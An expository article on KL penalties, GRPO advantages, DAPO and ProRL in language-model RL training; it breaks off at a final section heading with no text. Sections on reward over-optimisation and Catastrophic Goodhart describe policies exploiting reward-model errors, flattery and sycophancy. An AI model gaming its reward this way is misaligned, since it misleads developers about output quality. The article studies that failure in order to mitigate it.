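# KL penalties and drift-weighted advantages in RLHF and reasoning training

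## Policy drift, advantages and the two uses of a log-ratio

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a late stage of language model training. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each update changes the probabilities the model assigns to individual tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its text. Suppose that, partway through training, one token has become more likely than it was under an earlier version of the model. The trainer can discourage this drift by subtracting a term called a KL penalty from the training objective. The trainer can also use the size and direction of the drift to decide how strongly to update the token. *FIPO* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the first approach as the traditional view, in which drift is a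 "regularization cost", and adopts the second, in which it is a "directional signal".

Both uses start from the logarithm of a ratio between two probabilities. They may compare the current model with different earlier models, and the same change in a token's probability may count for the token in one use and against it in the other. The log-ratio also enters the update in a different place in each use.

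### Policies, rewards and advantages

In RL, a language model is called a policy, written π_θ, where θ stands for the model's weights. Given a prompt and the text so far, the policy is a probability distribution over the next token. Choosing a token is an action, and the chosen token is added to the end of the text. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, points out that language is a convenient case because nothing random happens between actions, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities.

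The reward is a response's score, and there are two main ways to produce it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on human demonstrations. They then train a separate reward model on pairs of responses that human annotators have compared, and run RL with its scores as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. One rule compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known results, a compiler ran code against test cases, and a second rule rewarded the required format. The developers did not use neural reward models for these reasoning tasks because they had found that such models could be exploited during long RL runs.

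That difference is relevant to the KL penalty, which is traditionally used in RLHF to stop the policy from over-optimising an imperfect reward model. Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, says that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty. Lambert's companion chapter, *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that many adaptations of the same code for reasoning training switch it off.

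A raw reward says little by itself, since a score of 1 is unremarkable on a prompt where every response scores 1. RL methods therefore work with the advantage: how much better an action did than a baseline. In the textbook definition the baseline is the return, or total future reward, that the policy would obtain on average from the same point. The policy gradient, the basic update rule, then reads

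$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where x is the prompt, y_t the token at position t and y_{<t} the tokens before it. The gradient on the right is the direction in weight space that makes the token more likely. The advantage A_t sets how far to go, and its sign sets whether to go that way or the opposite way. Any method that multiplies A_t by a positive number changes the distance and leaves the sign alone.

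### GRPO term by term

Most of the reasoning methods of 2025 and 2026 build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward at every token. The critic is usually about as large as the policy itself, and GRPO does without it. For each prompt, GRPO samples G responses from a recent snapshot of the model, the rollout policy π_old. It scores them and computes for response i

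$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and half of the eight responses in a group are correct, the correct responses get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If two of the eight are correct, the advantages are about +1.73 and −0.58, so a rare success gets a larger advantage. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero.

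GRPO maximises an average of contributions from single tokens. Token t of response i contributes

$$J_{i,t}=\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}].$$

The average runs first over the tokens of a response, then over the G responses in a group, and finally over prompts. The probability ratio ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under π_old. The trainer usually takes several gradient steps on one batch of responses, and after the first step the policy differs slightly from the one that generated them. Weighting each token by ρ, a technique called importance sampling, corrects for this difference.

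The min and clip operations limit how far one batch can change a token's probability. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good response is no longer pushed up once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token in a bad response is no longer pushed down once its ratio falls below 0.8. A token that has moved the wrong way keeps its full gradient, so clipping does not block movement back towards π_old. The value of ε varies a good deal in practice. The first RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 used ε = 10, which lets a token become eleven times as likely before clipping applies.

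The last term is the KL penalty, weighted by the coefficient β. It measures how far π_θ has moved from the reference policy π_ref, a frozen earlier model. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001.

The advantage in this formula has an index i for the response but none for the token, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves why. The reward arrives only at the end and is not discounted, so the return after any token of response i is r_i. GRPO computes the baseline once per prompt, so the return minus the baseline is the same for a decisive step in a proof as for the filler words before it.

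Every token in a response gets the same advantage when a group average replaces the critic. PPO also receives only one reward, at the end of the response, but its critic revises its prediction as the response unfolds, which gives each token a separate advantage. Tokens with equal advantages can still receive different updates, because the ratio ρ multiplies each token's gradient and clipping can remove it. Drift weights are meant to provide credit assignment, which is finding the tokens that earned the reward. Neither the ratio nor clipping was designed to do this.

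### A log-ratio has a sign and a KL divergence does not

The log-ratio of a sampled token is its log-probability under the current policy minus its log-probability under an earlier one. It is positive if the token has become more likely and negative if less likely. The following three-token response shows how much the log-ratio depends on the choice of earlier policy.

| Token | π_ref | π_old | π_θ | Log-ratio to π_ref | Log-ratio to π_old |
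|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.588 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.105 | −0.105 |

The probability of token 1 has not changed. Token 2's probability rose from 0.20 to 0.30 earlier in the run and from 0.30 to 0.36 during the current batch. Token 3's did not change until the current batch, when it fell. A token's probability can fall even in a correct response, because all tokens share the same weights and an update made for one context changes the probabilities in others.

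KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio over tokens drawn from the first of the two distributions, here π_θ. The average runs over everything the policy might have written at that position, and it is never negative. Position 3 shows how a negative log-ratio fits into a positive average. Suppose that only one other token is possible there. Its probability must have risen from 0.20 to 0.28, a log-ratio of 0.336. The KL divergence from π_θ to π_ref at that position is then

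$$0.72\times(-0.105)+0.28\times 0.336\approx 0.018.$$

The sampled token became less likely and the alternative more likely, but the divergence shows only that the distribution changed. The log-ratio is needed to tell whether training has made a particular token more or less likely.

In practice, trainers rarely sum over the whole vocabulary. They estimate the divergence from the tokens the model sampled, as Lambert explains, so even a KL penalty is usually computed from a list of log-ratios like those in the table.

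### Two earlier models to measure against

A KL penalty usually measures drift from π_ref, over the whole run. A drift weight, the factor that multiplies a token's advantage, may instead measure drift from π_old, within one training iteration. For token 2, the log-ratio is 0.588 to π_ref and 0.182 to π_old. When the current batch was sampled, the current policy was identical to π_old, so every log-ratio to π_old was zero, but token 2's log-ratio to π_ref was already 0.405.

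The training loop in *DeepSeekMath* sets both anchors by copying the current policy. An outer loop copies it into π_ref. Inside that loop, each step copies it into π_old, samples a batch and makes one or more updates. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, each rollout produced 8,192 responses, which the developers split into 16 mini-batches with one update each, so π_old lasted for 16 updates. They replaced π_ref with the latest policy every 400 updates, 25 times as long. Over the run of 10,400 updates, the penalty therefore measured the policy's distance from its most recent reference, not its full distance from the starting model.

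A weight based on log-ratios to π_old can have an effect only if training makes more than one update per batch. On the first update, the policy still equals π_old, so the log-ratios are all zero and the weight is the same for every token. Lambert describes one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice. The original DeepSeekMath run made only one, so such a weight would have had no effect at any point in that run. The main experiments in *FIPO* made eight.

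A KL penalty can also use the near anchor. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists π_old as a typical choice for the fixed policy in a KL term meant to keep single updates small, and *FIPO* sometimes uses "reference policy" to mean π_old. Even π_old can be ambiguous, because the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them may assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In the experiments of *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a stable training method collapsed when the researchers limited drift from a recomputed policy instead of the one that had generated the data.

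### The same movement as a charge and as a weight

The two uses also enter the update at different places. PPO-based RLHF puts the penalty in the reward: each token receives −β times its log-ratio to π_ref, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Shen and colleagues add that implementations compute these penalties once, when the model generates the responses, and then hold them fixed. In the example, token 2's penalty would stay at 0.405β throughout the batch, even after its log-ratio had grown to 0.588. GRPO instead subtracts the penalty as a separate term in the objective, and the trainer recomputes that term from the current policy at each update.

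A drift weight multiplies the advantage and leaves the reward and the penalty term unchanged. The simplest weight is the exponential of the token's own log-ratio to π_old (FIPO's weight also includes the log-ratios of later tokens). For the three tokens, the simple weight is 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9, and these are also the modified advantages if the response was correct and its advantage is +1. Token 2's probability has already risen, so the weight strengthens the upward push on it, while the GRPO penalty pushes it back down towards its old value of 0.20.

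A drift weight is not a KL penalty with the sign reversed, because the two can push a token's probability in the same direction. If the response was wrong and its advantage is −1, the weight changes token 2's advantage to −1.2 and lowers its probability further, and the penalty lowers it too. The penalty depends only on the token's probability relative to π_ref, whereas the direction of the weight's effect depends on the advantage. For the same reason, the two behave differently when every response in a group gets the same reward. All advantages are then zero, so the weight has no effect, while the penalty still pulls the policy back toward π_ref.

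A method can use both or neither. Many of these methods also keep clipping, which uses only the ratio to π_old. Token 2's ratio to π_old is exactly 1.2, which is the upper edge of the clipping range when ε = 0.2. Its ratio of 1.8 to π_ref does not affect clipping.

### Two meanings of "advantage-weighted"

The literature uses "advantage-weighted" for two different operations, and only one of them concerns drift weights.

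In the older sense, the weights come from the advantages. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) designed *Advantage-Weighted Regression* to need only ordinary supervised learning. It trains the policy to imitate actions in stored data, multiplying the log-likelihood of each action by exp(A/β). They derive this weight by maximizing improvement over the policy that collected the data, while keeping the KL divergence from that policy below a limit. β comes from that constraint and acts as a temperature, with small values concentrating the training on the actions with the highest advantages.

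Exponential weights are always positive, so the policy still imitates actions with negative advantages, only less strongly. A policy gradient would instead lower their probability. With β = 1, an action with advantage +1 gets a weight of 2.72 and one with advantage −1 gets 0.37. The method remains in use. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a garment-folding competition, applies the same weights by sampling good actions more often instead of scaling their loss.

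In the newer sense, the weights multiply the advantages. The update is still a policy gradient and each advantage keeps its sign, but the weight scales how much of the update each token receives. These weights don't have to come from drift. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses a reward model's gradients to compute a predicted gain for each token, then turns the gains into positive weights that average 1 over the response. The weights therefore redistribute GRPO's uniform credit without changing its average, and the objective keeps the KL penalty against π_ref. Drift weights also multiply the advantages, but they are computed from log-ratios, so how much each token counts depends on the policy's own recent movement.

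## The KL penalty when the reward is a learned model of human preferences

In RLHF, drift from the reference policy is a cost. The trainer looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}],$$

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for a whole response and the divergence also covers whole responses. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, the reference policy is often the model that developers have already fine-tuned on demonstrations. With natural logarithms the unit of KL divergence is the nat, so β is the price of one nat of drift, in units of reward.

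### One trade-off in numbers

Best-of-n sampling shows the trade-off without any training. It generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Its KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n−1)/n, a formula used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Suppose the scores of single responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

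| n | Mean reward | KL (nats) | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 0.5 | Objective, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.58 | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 2.03 | 0.76 | −0.83 |

At β = 0.5, going from 4 responses to 16 raises the reward by 0.74 and the KL penalty by 0.60, so the reward minus the penalty increases. Going from 16 to 64 raises the reward by 0.58 and the penalty by 0.67, so the difference decreases. Of these three options, 64 responses is best with a smaller penalty per nat (β = 0.1), and 4 is best with a larger one (β = 1).

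Developers can also set a target KL and adjust β during training to reach it. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10* that the first RLHF work on language models did this, raising β by up to 2% per step when the KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below. Recent practice has mostly returned to a small fixed β.

### What the penalty guards against

The KL penalty is mainly meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. The reward model's training pairs typically come from the fine-tuned model before RL begins, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy close to this training distribution. When the policy moves farther away, the reward model has to extrapolate. Gao and colleagues give the example of response length. If longer answers were always better in the training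 data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

The penalty also discourages unnatural text. Lambert lists repeated text, switching between languages and strings of special characters among the symptoms of an over-optimised model. The reference policy gives such tokens very low probability, so the penalty for producing them is large. Raising a token's probability from one in a million to one half gives a log-ratio of 13.1, whereas doubling the probability of an ordinary word gives 0.69.

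A third purpose of the penalty is to preserve the model's earlier abilities, but it does this only indirectly, because the trainer measures the divergence only on the prompts used for RL. The developers of InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, found that its performance on public language benchmarks had regressed. Lambert explains that they added a separate term to the objective, which rewarded the policy for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text.

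### Reward over-optimisation as a function of KL

Over-optimisation means that the policy's score under the reward model keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. Gao and colleagues measured this with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters instead of human judges, because human judging would have required a very large number of labels. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked its score under both models. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

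The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In RL, a was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so a larger reward model tolerated more drift. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

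The RL curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where its derivative is zero, and returns to its starting value at d = exp(a/b). That is e times as far in d, and therefore about 7.4 times as far in KL. For best-of-n, the curve returns to its starting value at 4 times the KL of the peak. If the fits hold that far, a policy whose KL reaches these multiples of the best KL has lost all the reward it gained.

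Gao and colleagues also varied the penalty coefficient in a separate set of PPO runs. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. It made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would have. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters, and their gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement.

The pattern also appears outside PPO, in direct alignment methods, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same RL curve to these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, and got half the error of a quadratic fit in KL.

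Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they could not find a clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of gold rewards and prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)},$$

where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL budget. The two limits have separate causes. A policy that stays within K nats of a policy blind to reward can select only so strongly, which gives the square root of K. The comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows as the square root of log M. Once K exceeds about log M, further drift has no information behind it.

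Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the labels, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve had an R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a curve that grows with the square root of M. A curve that grows with log M reached 0.990, so these data barely distinguish the two logarithmic forms, although the predicted form fit better for the larger proxies. Multiplying the data by 500 only about doubles log M, so the drift that a reward model can support grows very slowly with the number of labels. The experiments tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the KL-regularised optimum. They did not include policy training,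 so they don't show whether the law holds during RL.

### Catastrophic Goodhart: why a small KL can hide a large error

A KL budget protects against a faulty reward only if a policy near the reference cannot gain much from the faults. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this condition can fail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

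They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the reward model's error. The effect of the KL penalty depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. For a heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero.

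The proof constructs such a policy by taking the responses with reward above some threshold t and raising their total probability to c/t, for a constant c. These responses are worth more than t each, so they contribute more than c to the average, however large t is. Their contribution to the KL divergence is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}.$$

Suppose the reward averages zero under the reference policy and exceeds a large t with probability t⁻³, and take c = 10. At t = 1,000, the new policy raises the probability of the extreme responses from one in a billion to 1%. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy. At t = 100,000, the added reward is still at least 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.0024 nats. The log-ratio is very large on the extreme responses, but the new policy produces them so rarely that the average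 log-ratio is close to zero.

The same construction fails with a normal distribution because the log-probability of exceeding t falls as −t²/2, so the KL divergence grows roughly as ct/2. At t = 1,000 it would be about 5,000 nats.

If large errors produce the heavy tail and true utility is light-tailed, the reward rises without limit, but the near-zero KL keeps average utility close to that of the reference policy. But Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound, the optimal policy reaches arbitrarily high utility as β approaches zero.

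These theorems show that bad low-KL policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models for heavy tails and found that the rewards were mostly consistent with light tails. They searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, scored unusually highly. If a policy output the highest-scoring of these 1% of the time, its KL divergence would rise by 13.35 nats and its reward by about 0.02. However, their theorem does not explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed if the reward model's errors were light-tailed and independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depended on utility, so that the responses the reward model most overrated were also worse than average.

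Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend the argument in two ways. They replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\left(\frac{P}{Q}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right],$$

which averages a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 at t = 1,000 and 16.1 at t = 100,000, so it rises while KL falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the reward gain finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards.

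They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on an artificially heavy-tailed reward. They made this reward by raising the size of each proxy score to a power of up to 10 and keeping its sign, which stretches the extremes but doesn't change the ranking of responses. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy drifted, while the proxy score generally kept climbing. Higher-order Rényi penalties gave smoother curves and kept the two scores in closer agreement. The shape of the reward therefore matters even when the ranking of responses stays the same. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary reward models have such heavy tails, and Zhang and colleagues say that widely used ones often appear light-tailed.

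A policy can over-optimise even a bounded reward, which has no heavy tails. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a theoretical model in which most outputs are good and an automated judge slightly overrates the rare bad ones. If the reference policy gives a bad output 1% of the time and the judge scores bad outputs one point above good ones, the optimal policy gives bad outputs 2.7% of the time at β = 1 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1. A check on typical outputs from the reference policy would miss the problem, since the judge errs on only 1% of them. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore choose outputs for expert labelling from a distribution tilted towards what a policy might produce after optimisation. In tests on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with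 labels on the original model's outputs did not.

### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Unlike reward hacking, loss of earlier abilities can occur even if the reward is correct. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied what determines how much a model forgets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO across dozens of hyperparameter settings and measured forgetting as the drop in performance on unrelated benchmarks. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with GRPO forgot much less.

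To find the cause, they built a task small enough to run to convergence. A three-layer network first learned to classify handwritten digits by parity and to recognise clothing, and then trained further on parity alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different output distributions solved the task. Plotted against KL divergence, forgetting on the clothing images followed the same curve for both training methods, with an R² of 0.96. Changes in the network's weights predicted forgetting less well, with an R² of 0.58 at best. The researchers also calculated the correct labelling closest to the original model, and supervised training on those labels forgot less than RL did. This supports their view that RL's advantage comes from sampling from the policy itself, which tends to lead to nearby solutions.

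Lambert quotes the R² of 0.96 without mentioning that it comes from the small digit task. For the language models, R² was 0.71. The best predictor of forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues found was KL(π_ref‖π_θ), which averages log-ratios over outputs of the original model, whereas an RLHF penalty uses KL(π_θ‖π_ref), which averages over outputs of the current policy. The penalty's direction did nearly as well on the digits, with an R² of 0.93. The RL runs had no KL penalty, so the study shows that less drift went with less forgetting but does not test whether penalizing drift would reduce forgetting further.

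Other papers found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but calculated each correlation from only six runs. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied visual tasks learned one after another and found that removing the KL term from GRPO made little difference.

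The choice of data on which a trainer measures KL may explain part of this inconsistency. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on forgetting in terms of the KL divergence on the old task's data. A penalty on the new task's data controls that divergence only if the two datasets are close. For example, a model can stay near its reference on every mathematics prompt in the training set and still change how it answers questions about history.

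### Is distance from the reference a proxy for harm?

The penalty rests on the assumption that harmful changes tend to lie far from the reference, but the log-ratio does not measure whether a change is good. Suppose the reference policy checks its arithmetic in 5% of responses and flatters the user in another 5%, and training raises each habit to 20%. Both changes have a log-ratio of 1.39 and receive the same penalty. Only the reward can distinguish them, and a reward model that gives flattery high scores will not. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generation, proves more generally that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference, the optimum of the penalised objective ranks them by proxy reward alone.

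The penalty can also hinder a change that developers want. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that with any positive β, a policy near the optimum can't make bad outputs even rarer without lowering its penalised return.

The same KL divergence can correspond to different amounts of optimisation or over-optimisation, depending on the method and the model size. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a comparable amount of optimisation, and they advise against using KL to compare different methods. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that, in models trained without a reference penalty, similar KL values accompanied severe over-optimisation at 2.8 billion parameters but no immediate collapse at 1 billion or 6.9 billion. A developer therefore cannot assume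 that a KL budget that is safe for one model is safe for another.

The clearest evidence that drift is not harmful in itself comes from changing the reward without restricting how far the policy can drift. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared an ordinary reward model with one fine-tuned to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. Policies trained with the ordinary model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained with the pessimistic model did not need it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that keeping the policy closer to the reference still leaves it optimising the wrong reward. Many developers drop the penalty when the reward is verifiable because the policy then has fewer reward errors to exploit.

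In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalise the size of the policy gradient instead of the policy's distance from the reference. They argue that exploited errors are often sharp peaks in the reward, where a slight change to a response causes a large change in its score. Their penalty steers training towards flatter regions and allows the policy to move far from the reference. In RLHF, it achieved a higher win rate than a KL penalty, as judged by a GPT model. It also stopped policies from exploiting a language model that graded mathematics answers. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas tokens are discrete, and the reward model can still be wrong in a flat region.

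## Reasoning training without and with the penalty: DAPO and ProRL

The main argument for the KL penalty in RLHF is much weaker when a program checks the answers. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) responded by dropping the penalty in *DAPO*. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) instead kept a small penalty in *Scaling Up RL*, a report from NVIDIA, but replaced the reference policy several times during training. Their method is called ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning.

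### DAPO's argument and its other changes

Yu and colleagues argue briefly that reasoning training doesn't need the KL penalty. RLHF aims to align a model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model, but teaching a model to write a long chain of thought before its answer can take the policy far from where it started. In their own run, for example, the model almost never checked or reconsidered its earlier steps at first, but did both later in training.

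The DAPO paper trained Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, ordinary GRPO reached 30% accuracy and DAPO reached 50%. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model with twice as many training steps as DAPO. DAPO has since become a common baseline, including for FIPO.

Among other changes to GRPO, DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. With a limit of 1.2, one batch can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to only 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise almost to 1 without reaching the limit. Equal limits therefore favour tokens that are already likely. In early runs, the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, fell quickly, and responses to the same prompt became nearly identical. Raising the upper limit slowed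 the fall in entropy.

Dynamic sampling discards any prompt whose 16 responses are all correct or all wrong, and draws new prompts until the batch is full. The advantages on the discarded prompts are all zero, so only a KL penalty could have contributed a gradient there. Combining dynamic sampling with a penalty therefore applies the penalty only to prompts that the model solves only some of the time.

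The token-level loss gives long responses more weight than they have in GRPO. GRPO first averages over the tokens of each response, so a response of 1,000 tokens and one of 9,000 have equal influence, and each token in the longer one has a ninth of the influence of a token in the shorter one. DAPO averages over all the tokens in a group at once, so every token has equal influence. For responses that run up against the length limit, Yu and colleagues first ignored those that were truncated, then added a gradual deduction for excessive length.

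| Changes, added in turn | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore truncated responses | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Deduct for excessive length | 41 |
| Token-level loss | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 |

None of these steps isolates the KL term, and the paper reports no run of DAPO with the penalty restored. The results show that reasoning training can succeed without the penalty, but not whether removing it contributed to the gain.

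### ProRL's moving reference

Liu and colleagues think the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to base models. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already wrote coherent chains of thought, and found that a penalty helped keep training stable and entropy up. They set β to 0.0001, used DAPO's dynamic sampling, and raised the upper clipping limit further, to 1.4.

As training went on, they saw the KL term increasingly dominate the loss while the policy's updates shrank. The gradient helps to explain this. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the number that multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability. For a token that clipping does not affect, it is

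$$\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i+\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right).$$

At the start of a run π_θ equals π_ref, so the second part is zero. It is −0.44β for a token whose probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.36, and it has no upper limit for a token that has become less likely. With β = 0.0001, a token that is 10,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference gets a push of about 1, as large as a typical advantage. The policy rarely samples such tokens, but one of NVIDIA's batches held 4,096 responses and could contain millions of tokens. Once the policy has learned most of what it can from the prompts, the upward and downward pushes from the advantages largely cancel across a batch, but the pull towards the reference does not, because it always points the same way.

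A reset removes this pull in five steps:

1. Train with the penalty and track the KL divergence, entropy, response length and scores on a validation set.
2. Stop when validation scores fall or level off, or when the KL divergence jumps.
3. Copy a recent snapshot of the policy into π_ref.
4. Clear the optimiser's state, the running averages of past gradients that it uses to scale each update.
5. Resume training, with new data or settings if needed.

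The reset changes only the point from which the penalty measures later drift, leaving the policy's abilities intact. If the new reference is a copy of the current policy, every log-ratio to π_ref returns to zero, so the penalty initially has no pull. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers had replaced the reference on a fixed schedule, whereas the NVIDIA team used the training curves to decide when to reset it.

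NVIDIA's training consisted of eight runs. When the researchers extended the first run, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. They reset the reference and the optimiser and resumed with the same settings, and validation scores improved again. Later runs added instruction-following data, a deduction for responses that failed to end properly, more responses per prompt and a longer context. After about 16,000 GPU-hours, scores had risen by about 15 points on mathematics, 14 on coding, 25 on science questions and 55 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from correct formatting, since the starting model had put its answers in the wrong kind of tag.

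The restart after the first run is the clearest evidence for resets, because the data and settings stayed the same, but the researchers changed the reference and the optimiser's state together, so either could have restored progress. They also compared GRPO with and without the penalty, but only looked at the effect on training dynamics. Entropy collapsed without the penalty. Either the penalty or DAPO's clipping slowed the collapse, and the final recipe used both.

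Other experiments give no simple rule for whether a KL penalty keeps training stable. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed on tasks with rare rewards once the researchers removed its penalty. However, that penalty measured drift from the rollout policy, and the models had no separate reference. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), GRPO's reward on an arithmetic game crashed to zero around step 900 despite a penalty against the reference policy with a coefficient of 0.001. The paper's explanation is that a KL penalty limits average drift but does not stop single responses from causing very large updates. The researchers tried only that coefficient.

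### Why a fixed reference can slow training

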